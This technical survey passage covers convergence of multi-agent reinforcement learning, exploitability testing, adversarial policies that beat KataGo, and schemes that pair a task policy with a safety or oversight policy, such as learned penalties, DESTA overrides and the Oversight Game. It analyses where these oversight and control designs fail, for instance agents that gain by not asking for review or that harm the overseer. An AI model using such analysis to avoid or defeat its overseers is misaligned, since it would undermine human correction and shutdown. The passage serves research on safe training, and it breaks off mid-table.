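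Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, get a similar effect by giving the agents very different learning rates. Each agent sees the state, its own action and the reward. After each episode, it estimates its policy gradient with REINFORCE, which multiplies the total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions it took. Some random exploration keeps the variance of this estimate bounded. The fast agent stays close to a best response, so the slow agent in effect improves its worst-case payoff.

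Let agent 1 be the slow agent, which tries to minimise V, and let V* be the minimax value. For any target error ε, the theorem guarantees that

(1/N) Σ [max over π₂ of V(π₁ⁱ, π₂)] ≤ V* + ε,

in expectation, summed over episodes i = 1, …, N. The number of episodes N is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game and the difficulty of reaching its states. The game must also have a positive probability of stopping at every step.

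A randomly chosen checkpoint of the slow agent is therefore hard to exploit on average. The theorem does not cover the slow agent's final policy or any policy of the fast agent. A developer could get robust policies for both agents by training twice and swapping their roles the second time. The agents must also agree in advance on which one is slow. The slow agent's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast agent's to ε^6, so at ε = 0.1 they differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents.

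Extragradient steps might converge even when both agents use the same learning rate. In experiments by Daskalakis and colleagues, the method converged in randomly generated games with several states. But the standard proof requires that the gradient steps never point away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this condition can fail even in a one-state game where the actions affect the probability of stopping, and they leave convergence as an open problem.

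### Decentralised Q-learning

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, put the fast and slow parts inside each agent, so neither agent needs a special role. An agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate estimate v(s) for each state. It chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities π(a), computed from q(s, a) at temperature τ, and updates

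q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/π(a)) [r + γv(s′) − q(s, a)],

v(s) ← v(s) + β[Σ π(b) q(s, b) − v(s)], summed over its actions b.

Dividing α by π(a) makes the values of rare and common actions update at the same average speed, and capping α/π(a) at 1 prevents overshooting. The step size β shrinks faster than α, so the state values eventually change much more slowly than the action values. Each state is then almost a fixed one-shot game, and q can track the opponent's current policy because the game changes so slowly. The agent observes only the state and its own actions and rewards, and does not need to know that an opponent exists.

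With suitable step sizes and a temperature that falls slowly to zero, the state values converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1, provided every state remains reachable whatever the agents do. If the temperature stops at a small positive level, it is enough that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, but a small error remains. Sayin and colleagues do not prove how fast the method converges.

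They also prove that a weighted time average of the policies converges to an equilibrium, but their proof does not cover the last iterate. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that the policies themselves may still cycle.

### Last-iterate convergence from rewards alone

Under bandit feedback, an agent sees the reward for the action it took but not what its other actions would have earned. Exploration then conflicts with last-iterate convergence, because the current policy has to try poor actions to learn about them. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, report the best possible rates for one-state games and show that seeing the opponent's actions speeds up convergence. The table compares these rates with two results for Markov games,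 leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Game | Policies | Does each agent see the other's actions? | Exploitability after t rounds | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Time average | No | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| One state | Current | No | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| One state | Current | Yes | t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Many states (Cai and colleagues) | Current | No | slightly slower than t^(−1/9) | over 500 times as many |
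| Many states (Zhang) | Current | No | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

The rates for current policies hold with high probability. If only expected exploitability matters, the best rate for one state when agents don't see each other's actions improves to t^(−1/3). Zhang's rate for many states matches the best high-probability rate for one state, so no method could improve on it without more feedback or further assumptions.

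Both methods for Markov games use a penalty that fades over time. Convergence is difficult because each change in the value estimates also changes the one-shot games that the policies are learning. Zhang's agents therefore keep these estimates fixed until they have visited every state at least once. They then move each estimate by a small, capped amount toward a running average of their observations, which updates faster than the estimates do. If the estimates lag far behind this average, the penalty fades more slowly.

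Both agents calculate the same value estimates without communicating, because they see the same states and each can infer the other's payoff from its own. This requires the game to be zero-sum and both agents to start with the same estimates.

Both results also assume a bound L on the expected time to get from any state to any other, whatever fixed policies the agents use. This is a strong assumption for oversight. Even if the two-state inspection game restarted after each episode, an overseer that always checked in state 1 would keep the agents out of state 2 forever, so no such bound would exist. For general Markov games, Cai and colleagues prove only the weaker result that average exploitability in the states the agents visit, assuming equilibrium play afterwards, falls as t^(−1/10).

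The bound's constants are also large. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, two actions per agent and L = 10, Zhang's bound falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum total discounted reward, only after about 3 trillion steps, even ignoring its unstated constant and logarithmic factors. Actual runs may converge much faster.

Convergence is much faster if the agents know the rules and see each other's current policies. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, Ma (2026) proves that under these conditions an optimistic, entropy-regularised update reaches an error of ε in a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving the error takes about twice as many updates. The theorem covers a class of zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps and at least three agents. Earlier work had shown the same rate for two agents.

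### Markov potential games

When interests mostly agree, independent policy gradient can converge without a fast and a slow learner. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game as one that has a function Φ such that

V₁(s; π₁′, π₂) − V₁(s; π₁, π₂) = Φ(s; π₁′, π₂) − Φ(s; π₁, π₂)

for every starting state s and all policies, and likewise for agent 2. A Markov game in which both agents always receive the same reward qualifies, with their common value as Φ. The Oversight Game, a model of an AI agent and its overseer, also builds on this structure.

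It follows that V₁ equals Φ plus a term that depends only on agent 2's policy. Since that term does not depend on agent 1's parameters, agent 1's policy gradient equals the gradient of Φ with respect to those parameters. The same holds for agent 2. If both agents update simultaneously with the same step size, they take one step of gradient ascent on Φ. With small enough steps, Φ never falls, which rules out cycles.

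Gradient dominance then ensures that any point where this ascent comes to rest is a Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues prove that at least one of the first T policy pairs is an ε-equilibrium, where T is proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients and 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from episodes. Halving ε therefore multiplies T by 4 with exact gradients and by 64 with estimated ones. Their theorem for exact gradients uses a step size of (1 − γ)³/(2nγA) for n agents with at most A actions each. For two agents with two actions each and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.00014.

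A game with states may not be a Markov potential game even if each state is a potential game on its own. In one of their examples, agent 1 gets 2 per step in the first state and agent 2 gets 2 per step in the second. Actions do not affect these immediate rewards, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the state switches when the agents choose different actions and stays the same when they choose the same one. Agent 1 earns more by staying in the first state and agent 2 earns more by leaving it, so they are effectively playing matching pennies. This game has no equilibrium without randomising, whereas every Markov potential game has one. The inspection game is not a potential game for the same reason.

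If every state is a potential game, a sufficient extra condition is that actions do not affect transitions between states. A task policy and an overseer will often violate this condition, because the overseer changes what happens next when it blocks an action.

### Identical rewards and a poor joint choice

Climbing Φ leads to an equilibrium but not necessarily to the best one. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrate this with the climbing game, in which both agents receive the same payoff:

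| | Agent 2 plays b₀ | Agent 2 plays b₁ | Agent 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint choice is (a₀, b₀). While both agents explore at random, however, a₀ averages about −6.3 and a₂ averages 3.7. For agent 2, b₀ averages about −6.3 and b₂ averages 1.7. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, two Q-learners therefore settled first on (a₂, b₂), which yields 5. Agent 2 then switched to b₁, which yields 6 against a₂, and agent 1 responded with a₁, which yields 7 against b₁. They stayed at (a₁, b₁) because a switch by either agent alone lowers the payoff. If agent 2 mixed b₀ with b₁, a₀ would beat a₁ once the share of b₀ exceeded 47%, but a₂ would still beat both until that share reached about 77%.

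Claus and Boutilier also tested learners that observe the other agent's actions and estimate a value for every pair of actions, but this did not help much. Such an agent can learn that (a₀, b₀) has a payoff of 11, but it still weights each payoff by how often its partner has chosen the corresponding action. In a related game, agents did reach the best equilibrium when they used some optimistic exploration rules, which favour actions that would have a high payoff if the partner matched them.

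A shared reward therefore does not by itself make a task policy and an overseer cooperate well. If miscoordination brings large penalties during early exploration, the two agents may learn a safe but inferior routine with no gradient leading away from it.

### Convergence from a nearby start

Outside zero-sum and potential games, guarantees for policy gradient are mostly local, which is unsurprising given that even stationary coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find in general-sum Markov games. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria in General Stochastic Games*, ask which equilibria attract learners that start nearby. Let v(π) list each agent's policy gradient at the joint policy π. They call an equilibrium π* stable if

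v(π) · (π − π*) < 0 for every other π close to π*.

Small gradient steps from nearby policies then reduce the distance to π*. The equilibrium of the inspection game does not meet this condition because nearby gradients only rotate the pair of policies around it, so the expression is zero.

Learning that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with probability as high as desired, provided the step sizes are small enough and shrink suitably. The speed depends on how strongly the equilibrium attracts learning and on the feedback the agents receive. Suppose the expression above is at most −μ times the squared distance to the equilibrium, for some positive μ. With exact gradients and a constant step size, the distance shrinks exponentially. When agents estimate gradients from their own rewards with REINFORCE, the expected squared distance after n episodes is of order 1/√n,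 so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many episodes.

Convergence is fastest at strict equilibria, where neither agent randomises and any deviation lowers the return of the agent that makes it. A modified update reaches such an equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes, even with noisy gradients. It adds up all past gradient steps and converts the total into valid probabilities only when the agent acts, so a few bad estimates cannot push the policy away again.

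Giannou and colleagues explain that the result has to be local because a game may have several equilibria or a limit cycle that attracts other starting points, and because an unlucky run of noise can carry learners out of the region that leads to π*. Their theorems cover policies stored as tables of probabilities. In practice, a developer will rarely know whether training has started close enough to π*. An equilibrium can also attract learners whether or not it is good. The pair (a₁, b₁) in the climbing game and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are both strict equilibria, so learners that start near either one are likely to end up there.

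## Telling convergence from cycling in a training run

Few of these theorems cover a pair of large neural networks, so a developer has to measure whether a particular run has converged. The usual evidence is a levelled-off reward curve, but in the inspection game the curve can look the same whether the agents are cycling or at the equilibrium.

### What a flat reward curve can hide

In the inspection game, the task agent's payoff averages 0 and the overseer's averages −1 over each full cycle, exactly their equilibrium values.

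Within a lap of the largest circle, the task agent's payoff swings between about −0.32 and 0.32, and the overseer's between about −1.79 and −0.21. But a lap takes only about 31 updates at a step size of 0.05, so a plot smoothed over a few hundred updates shows two nearly flat lines. Sampling noise also hides the swings. With ten episodes per update, the standard error of the task agent's average payoff is about 0.27 near equilibrium, almost as large as the swing's amplitude of 0.32.

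A self-play win rate is even less informative, because a policy playing a copy of itself in a symmetric game wins 50% of the decisive games on average, however strong it is.

Garrido-Merchán argues that the reward against training opponents measures the pair of policies, not either policy alone. He concludes that self-play reward curves are uninformative about quality, except when the agents share a reward and a central controller chooses all their actions. This goes slightly too far, because a curve that keeps swinging rules out convergence, although a flat curve can't show that training has converged.

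Policies can stop changing without having reached an equilibrium, as happened when the Q-learners in matching pennies stopped exploring. In the inspection game, a learning rate that shrinks to zero could stop a run at p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, far from equilibrium.

### Computing exploitability exactly

Exploitability, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response, exposes such a stop.

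At p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, the overseer's payoff is −1.75. Always checking would raise it to −1, a gain of 0.75. The task agent gets 0 whatever it does, so it can't gain by changing its strategy, and the exploitability is 0.75. Around the largest circle, exploitability varies between 0.25 and about 1.06. It never comes close to zero, so a plot of it over training distinguishes this cycle from convergence.

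Papers differ on the name. Srinivasan and colleagues call the sum of the gains NashConv. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) does too, but uses "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of agents, so figures for two-agent games can differ by a factor of two depending on which measure is reported.

In a game with states, finding the best response means solving the Markov decision process that the frozen partner creates. An exact solution takes about 30 microseconds in Leduc, a miniature form of poker. Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

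### Training a new opponent against the frozen policy

In large games, reinforcement learning can supply an approximate best response:

1. Freeze the policy under test.
2. Train a new opponent to maximise its own payoff against that policy.
3. Play fresh games between the two, and compare the opponent's average payoff with what the policy's current partner gets.
4. Repeat with the other policy frozen, and add the gains.

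Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound, because no trained opponent can do better than a best response. For instance, if training at p = 1/2 produced an overseer that checks 80% of the time, the measured gain would be 0.55 instead of 0.75.

Timbers and colleagues tested how loose this bound is in games where they could calculate the exact value. Their neural-network opponents recovered between 86% and 97% of that value in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, but only 69% in a larger poker game against a policy that always calls.

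The search can also fail completely. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess agent, they found exploits for an early checkpoint but none for checkpoints with at least twice as much training. The later agent was almost certainly exploitable, since it could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5. The search probably failed because a new opponent that never wins gets no signal to learn from. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same method has succeeded against comparable policies.

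In games like chess, an excellent player with one losing line is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest reporting exploitability together with how much training the opponent needed to win.

Testing a learner against a strong existing policy does not replace training a new opponent against it. In Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium policy playing a weak learner won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an alternative that takes less compute. It searches for game situations that a policy handles badly, and it does not train an opponent.

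### Comparing every checkpoint with every other

A developer can build a cross-play table without new training by saving checkpoints throughout the run, playing every checkpoint of one agent against every checkpoint of the other, and recording the average payoffs. In a symmetric game, the checkpoints of a single policy can play each other.

The invented figures below show how often the sixth checkpoint beats each earlier one in three different runs:

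| Run | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 88% | 84% | 77% | 69% | 60% |
| Cycle of length three | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Forgetting | 30% | 45% | 62% | 66% | 60% |

The newest checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time in every run, so a developer who checked only that win rate could not tell the runs apart. Under steady progress, the win rate rises with the age of the opponent. In the cycle, it goes up and down, and the full table repeats, so checkpoint 6 has the same results as checkpoint 3. A policy that forgets does well against recent opponents but loses to old ones that its predecessors could beat. Unlike a cycling policy, it does not return to any earlier policy.

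The same signs appear when the two agents have different roles. In the inspection game, the task policy saved at p = 1/2 and q = 1/4 gets −0.5 against the overseer from a quarter of a lap later, which checks half the time. The overseer from three quarters of a lap later never checks, so it has lost its defence against this old policy, which gets +0.5.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can hide a cycle. If a developer saved one every 31 updates in this game, all of them would come from nearly the same point on the circle, and the table would look as if the run had converged. Saving checkpoints at irregular intervals avoids this.

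For agents that share a reward, Garrido-Merchán recommends pairing agents from independent runs. A pair can score well together by relying on private conventions, which fail with an unfamiliar partner.

### Why one rating hides a cycle

Developers often compress such a table into Elo ratings, which give each player a single number R. The predicted probability that player A beats player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

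Ratings work if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Suppose instead that three policies play like rock, paper and scissors, each beating one of the others 80% of the time. All three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing.

Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. With a second copy of scissors in the pool, rock wins 60% of its games on average and paper wins 40%. Rock now has a higher rating than paper, although paper still beats it 80% of the time.

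Adding up the rating leads between successive checkpoints can make a cycling agent appear to improve. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If each checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time, 30 steps around a cycle add up to a gain of about 2,100 points, even if the agent has not improved.

### Where cycles lie in real games

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone, and there are few distinct ways to play extremely well, but average players can have many styles that counter each other. The spinning top in the title describes this range of styles, which is narrow at the top and bottom and wide in the middle.

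"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can contain very long cycles among strategies of intermediate skill. In Go, players can encode an identity number in their opening moves, read the opponent's number, and look up in a fixed table which of them should deliberately lose. Suitable tables create cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows only that long cycles exist.

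To study more ordinary play, they sampled around 1,000 search-based players per game. They computed an equilibrium among the players, grouped the players it used into the top cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. In the real games they tested, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller among the strongest players. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

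Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated learning with populations of different sizes, at each step replacing the oldest player with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the strongest policies in almost all the real games. In an artificial game with only cyclic relations, no population size prevented cycling.

Even a very strong self-play agent can still be part of a cycle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained to beat a superhuman Go program. These opponents lose to human amateurs, whom the program would easily beat. If researchers sampled only the program, one of these opponents and an amateur, the equilibrium would use all three about equally, and the amateur would share the top cluster with the program. The shape of the spinning top therefore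 depends on which strategies researchers sample, and a sample of search-based players of varying strength is unlikely to include one trained to exploit a particular opponent.

### How superhuman Go programs fared

The program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go system, which learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Wang and colleagues froze it and trained new opponents that could query its network but not see its weights. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the opponents won more than 97% of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, an opponent won 72% of the games.

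If the players alternate colours, perfect play wins at least half of its games against anyone. A policy that wins only 3% against some opponent therefore falls at least 47 percentage points short of that guarantee, despite years of self-play training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn, and they also built a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Newly trained opponents defeated all three:

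| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Best reported win rate of a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against the particular opponents used in training, and more search weakened several of the attacks. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

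The nine-round experiment shows why a cross-play table is not enough. With at least 16 positions searched per move, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers also generally did well against earlier defenders, so the table looked like steady progress on both sides. But an opponent trained separately against the final defender, with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 positions, but the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536. A cross-play table includes only opponents from the run, so it can reveal a cycle among them but cannot give an upper bound on exploitability.

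The same caution applies to a later architecture. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer and convolutional layers and cut an old attacker's estimated success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new opponent against their network.

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against it with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts this advantage at about 17 points. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he lost the first game badly but won the match 2–1. Matches like this measure how well KataGo plays against a strong general player, not how exploitable it is.

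Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because training against an opponent with the same blind spots does little to correct them. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences in their nine rounds. They suggest generating varied attacks with less compute, training against populations of policies, and using equilibrium-seeking methods like the one used in DeepNash.

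## Training a task policy together with a safety policy

A developer who wants a policy to be both useful and safe can subtract a safety penalty from its reward, but must then choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, the policy accepts the harm. If it is too large, the policy may avoid the task. Handing safety to a second learner removes the need to choose a size in advance, at the price of creating a game. The designs below differ in what that second learner controls:

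| Design | What the safety side controls | Task side's reward | Safety side's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | The price of each unit of safety cost | Task reward, minus price × excess cost | Price × excess cost |
| Override | When to take over, and which action to take then | Task reward of the executed action | Minus the safety cost, minus a charge per takeover |
| Ask and oversee | Whether to review an action, if the agent asks | Minus violations and the costs of asking and overseeing | The same as the task side's |

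### A learned penalty

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost to the ordinary reward and sets a limit d on it. Let V_R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and V_C(π) its expected total cost. The aim is to maximise V_R(π) while keeping V_C(π) at or below d. The standard method turns this into a zero-sum game:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of V_R(π) − λ(V_C(π) − d) ].

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of safety cost. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, so the "safety policy" is a single number for each constraint.

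Suppose that a task agent gets a reward of 1 for each shortcut, nobody checks its work, and the developer allows shortcuts in at most a quarter of episodes. If the agent takes a shortcut in a fraction p of episodes and λ is the weight of the penalty for exceeding the limit, the payoff is p − λ(p − 1/4). Its slope in p is 1 − λ, which is zero at the equilibrium, λ = 1 and p = 1/4. The best policy has to randomise, unlike in an ordinary decision process.

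If the multiplier learns α times as fast as the policy, gradient learning follows

dp/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = α(p − 1/4).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 1/4),

which describes a spring without friction, so p and λ circle their equilibrium much as p and q do in the inspection game. With α = 1 and a start at p = 1/2 and λ = 1, the shortcut rate again swings between 0 and 50% and averages 25%. The run as a whole meets the limit, but the current policy breaks it half the time.

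The quantity (p − 1/4)² + (λ − 1)²/α stays constant, so if the multiplier starts 0.2 away from its equilibrium value, p swings by 0.2/√α on either side of the limit. Quadrupling the multiplier's learning rate halves the swing but does not remove it.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat. The ordinary update adds up past excess costs, which engineers call integral control. It responds late, because the sum keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit. Their controller adds a proportional term and a derivative term:

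λ = K_I × (sum of excess costs so far) + K_P × (current excess cost) + K_D × (latest rise in cost).

The controller replaces negative values of λ, the sum and the latest rise with zero.

The proportional term supplies the missing friction. If it has strength β, the equation for the shortcut rate becomes

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 1/4) − β · dp/dt.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the swings shrink about fivefold per cycle. At β = 2 or more, p settles without oscillating. For the general case, Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. The curvature of the reward and the cost already damps the oscillations somewhat, and the proportional term adds damping in the direction in which the cost changes. In the shortcut example, the derivative term slows each rise in p but does not shrink the swings.

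They tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which touching a hazard adds to the cost. The ordinary multiplier produced oscillations or slow overshoots in most of these tasks. In a task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term eliminated them at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the robot still earned a good reward. A faster multiplier without the extra terms also reduced the oscillations, as the formula for the shortcut example predicts, but λ then jumped between extremes and the reward fell. The derivative term prevented overshoots despite noisy cost estimates.

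Later evidence is less favourable to this controller. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost during training was lower with the controller (13.7 against 16.7), but the 99th percentile was higher (83 against 64). No method with a multiplier converged on Reacher, another of the paper's tasks.

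### Guarantees for the final policy

Oscillations that die down in an experiment do not prove that the final policy will meet its limits, and for a long time the proofs covered only averages. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a natural-policy-gradient method from 2020 with a guarantee for the average of its iterates, and later variants with last-iterate guarantees for a single constraint. A guarantee on the average is particularly weak for safety limits, because a randomly drawn checkpoint meets the limit only on average over the draw, and the one a developer deploys may violate it badly.

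In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) obtain a single policy by adding an entropy bonus of strength τ to the policy's objective and shrinking the multiplier λ slightly at every update. The bonus damps the swings and also ensures that the right λ determines the policy. Without a bonus, every shortcut rate p in the example is a best response to λ = 1. With τ = 0.1, the best response to λ = 1.11 is p = 25%. The response is still sensitive to λ, since p would be 50% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 1.2. A smaller bonus distorts the objective less but makes errors in λ more harmful.

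In the simplest version, the policy takes one step after each change in the multiplier. Lu and colleagues prove that the policy stays close to the best response to the current multiplier if the multiplier changes slowly enough. At the end, they freeze the multiplier and train the deployable policy against it.

If the policy starts close to its first best response, the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε^3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The factor is 32 without that starting condition, and 4 if the policy nearly reaches its best response before every multiplier update. Unlike many earlier proofs, this one doesn't assume that every state is a possible starting state, but it does assume that some policy meets all the limits with some margin. The main theorems cover policies stored as tables, with exact gradients,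 and the experiments use small problems of that kind.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies optimistic updates to language models. In the paper's smallest test, a model chooses between two responses and may give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. With equal step sizes, the optimistic version converges while the ordinary version keeps oscillating. Li, Ju and Shroff prove exponential convergence when training adjusts the response probabilities directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the best policy, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update.

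Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They updated the policy with an ordinary algorithm and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. This model scored higher on both measures than one trained with ordinary updates. But they had deliberately chosen step sizes large enough to destabilise the ordinary method, and they scored the results with the same two reward models used in training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the correction stabilises training than that it makes the model safer.

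This correction is closely related to Stooke and colleagues' 2020 controller. An optimistic step of size η changes λ by η times the current excess cost plus η times the latest change in it. Apart from the cut-offs at zero, the controller makes the same change when K_I = K_P = η and K_D = 0. The language-model experiment applies it to the logarithm of λ. So the theory of optimistic updates gives one explanation of why a proportional term damps the swings.

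### A safety policy that can override

A multiplier changes what a policy gets rewarded for, but it cannot stop an action. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, give the safety side that power. At each step, three policies act in order:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety policy proposes an alternative, without randomising.
3. The intervention policy sees both proposals and picks the one that the system executes.

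The task policy receives the task reward of the executed action, whichever policy proposed it. The other two policies receive the negative of the safety cost, minus a fixed penalty c whenever they take over. Without this penalty, they could control every state without reducing their reward, and the task might never get done.

The best rule is to intervene when doing so lowers the expected discounted safety cost by more than the intervention charge, c. If the charge is 1 and the harm is 4, the safety policy should override any action that has more than a one-in-four chance of causing the harm. Because the calculation includes future costs, the policy can also learn to intervene well before the danger.

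Mguni and colleagues prove that, for any given task policy, repeated value updates find the best intervention rule and safe actions, and that a form of Q-learning does so with probability 1. With linear approximation, learning converges to a unique point whose error, at γ = 0.99, is at most about seven times the smallest the approximation allows.

These theorems show how to compute the safety side's best response to a fixed task policy, so they support using DESTA to make a pretrained policy safer. They do not show that the policies converge when trained together, although the paper's broader statements about reaching a stable point of the game could suggest that they do.

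Following the theorems, one would compute the intervention rule directly, by comparing the value of taking over with the value of waiting. But training became unstable when Mguni and colleagues learned the rule and these values at the same time, so they trained the intervention policy as a separate learner with its own reward.

The case for joint training is experimental. DESTA, which trains a task policy together with a safety policy, was tested in Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Drifting too far to either side counted as a violation. Over five random seeds, DESTA achieved a higher score and lower safety costs than standard single-policy methods, including two with learned penalties. It also had the lowest safety costs during training.

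Frozen Lake is a grid with hazardous cells. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, entering a dangerous cell carries a penalty of 10, and an intervention carries a penalty of 0.1. The reward signal is noisy, and the agent receives it only 70% of the time. DESTA learned the task faster than the other methods and had the lowest safety cost. It intervened mostly near the start, where one of two equally rewarding directions leads into danger. In a third environment, it also made a pretrained unsafe policy safe without stopping it from reaching the goal. These environments are small and their hazards are clearly marked, so the results provide little evidence about harms that are hard to recognise.

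### An agent that asks for oversight

An override needs a safety policy that watches every action. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, consider systems that act too often for this. They freeze a pretrained policy and wrap it in a small game. At each step the frozen policy proposes an action, the agent chooses to play or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee:

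| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The paper's first theorem assumes a Markov potential game, in which each side's value is the shared potential Φ plus a term that depends only on the other side's policy. It also assumes that the human's term, U_human, does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in a single state (the ask-burden condition), meaning that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

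Under these assumptions, if such a switch does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the human's value either. Because the human's policy stays fixed, the change in the agent's value equals the change in Φ, which therefore cannot be negative. The human's value changes by the same amount plus the change in U_human, which also cannot be negative.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward, but the theorem then reduces to the statement that whatever helps one side helps the other. Overman and Bayati also describe a version with different rewards, in which the human's only correction is to shut the system down. In that version, an agent that expects a positive value from going ahead never gains by asking. Going ahead without asking does not hurt the human, because the construction assumes that the human's expected value from going ahead is at least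 as high as the agent's. That assumption fails for an agent that gains by harming the human, which is a case where one would most want oversight.

The second theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts penalties for each unsafe action, for asking and for overseeing. Among the policy pairs that never execute an unsafe action from a given start, the pair with the lowest oversight penalty is an equilibrium, provided that only safe deviations count. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since neither side can reduce a shared penalty that is already at its minimum. If each correction lowers expected task value by at most ε, the total loss in task performance is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

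Neither theorem says that learning will find the safe equilibrium. Take a risky step from the tool-use experiment described below, with an 80% chance of a violation that costs 40, and a cost of 3 each for asking and overseeing. Ignoring later rewards, both sides receive:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
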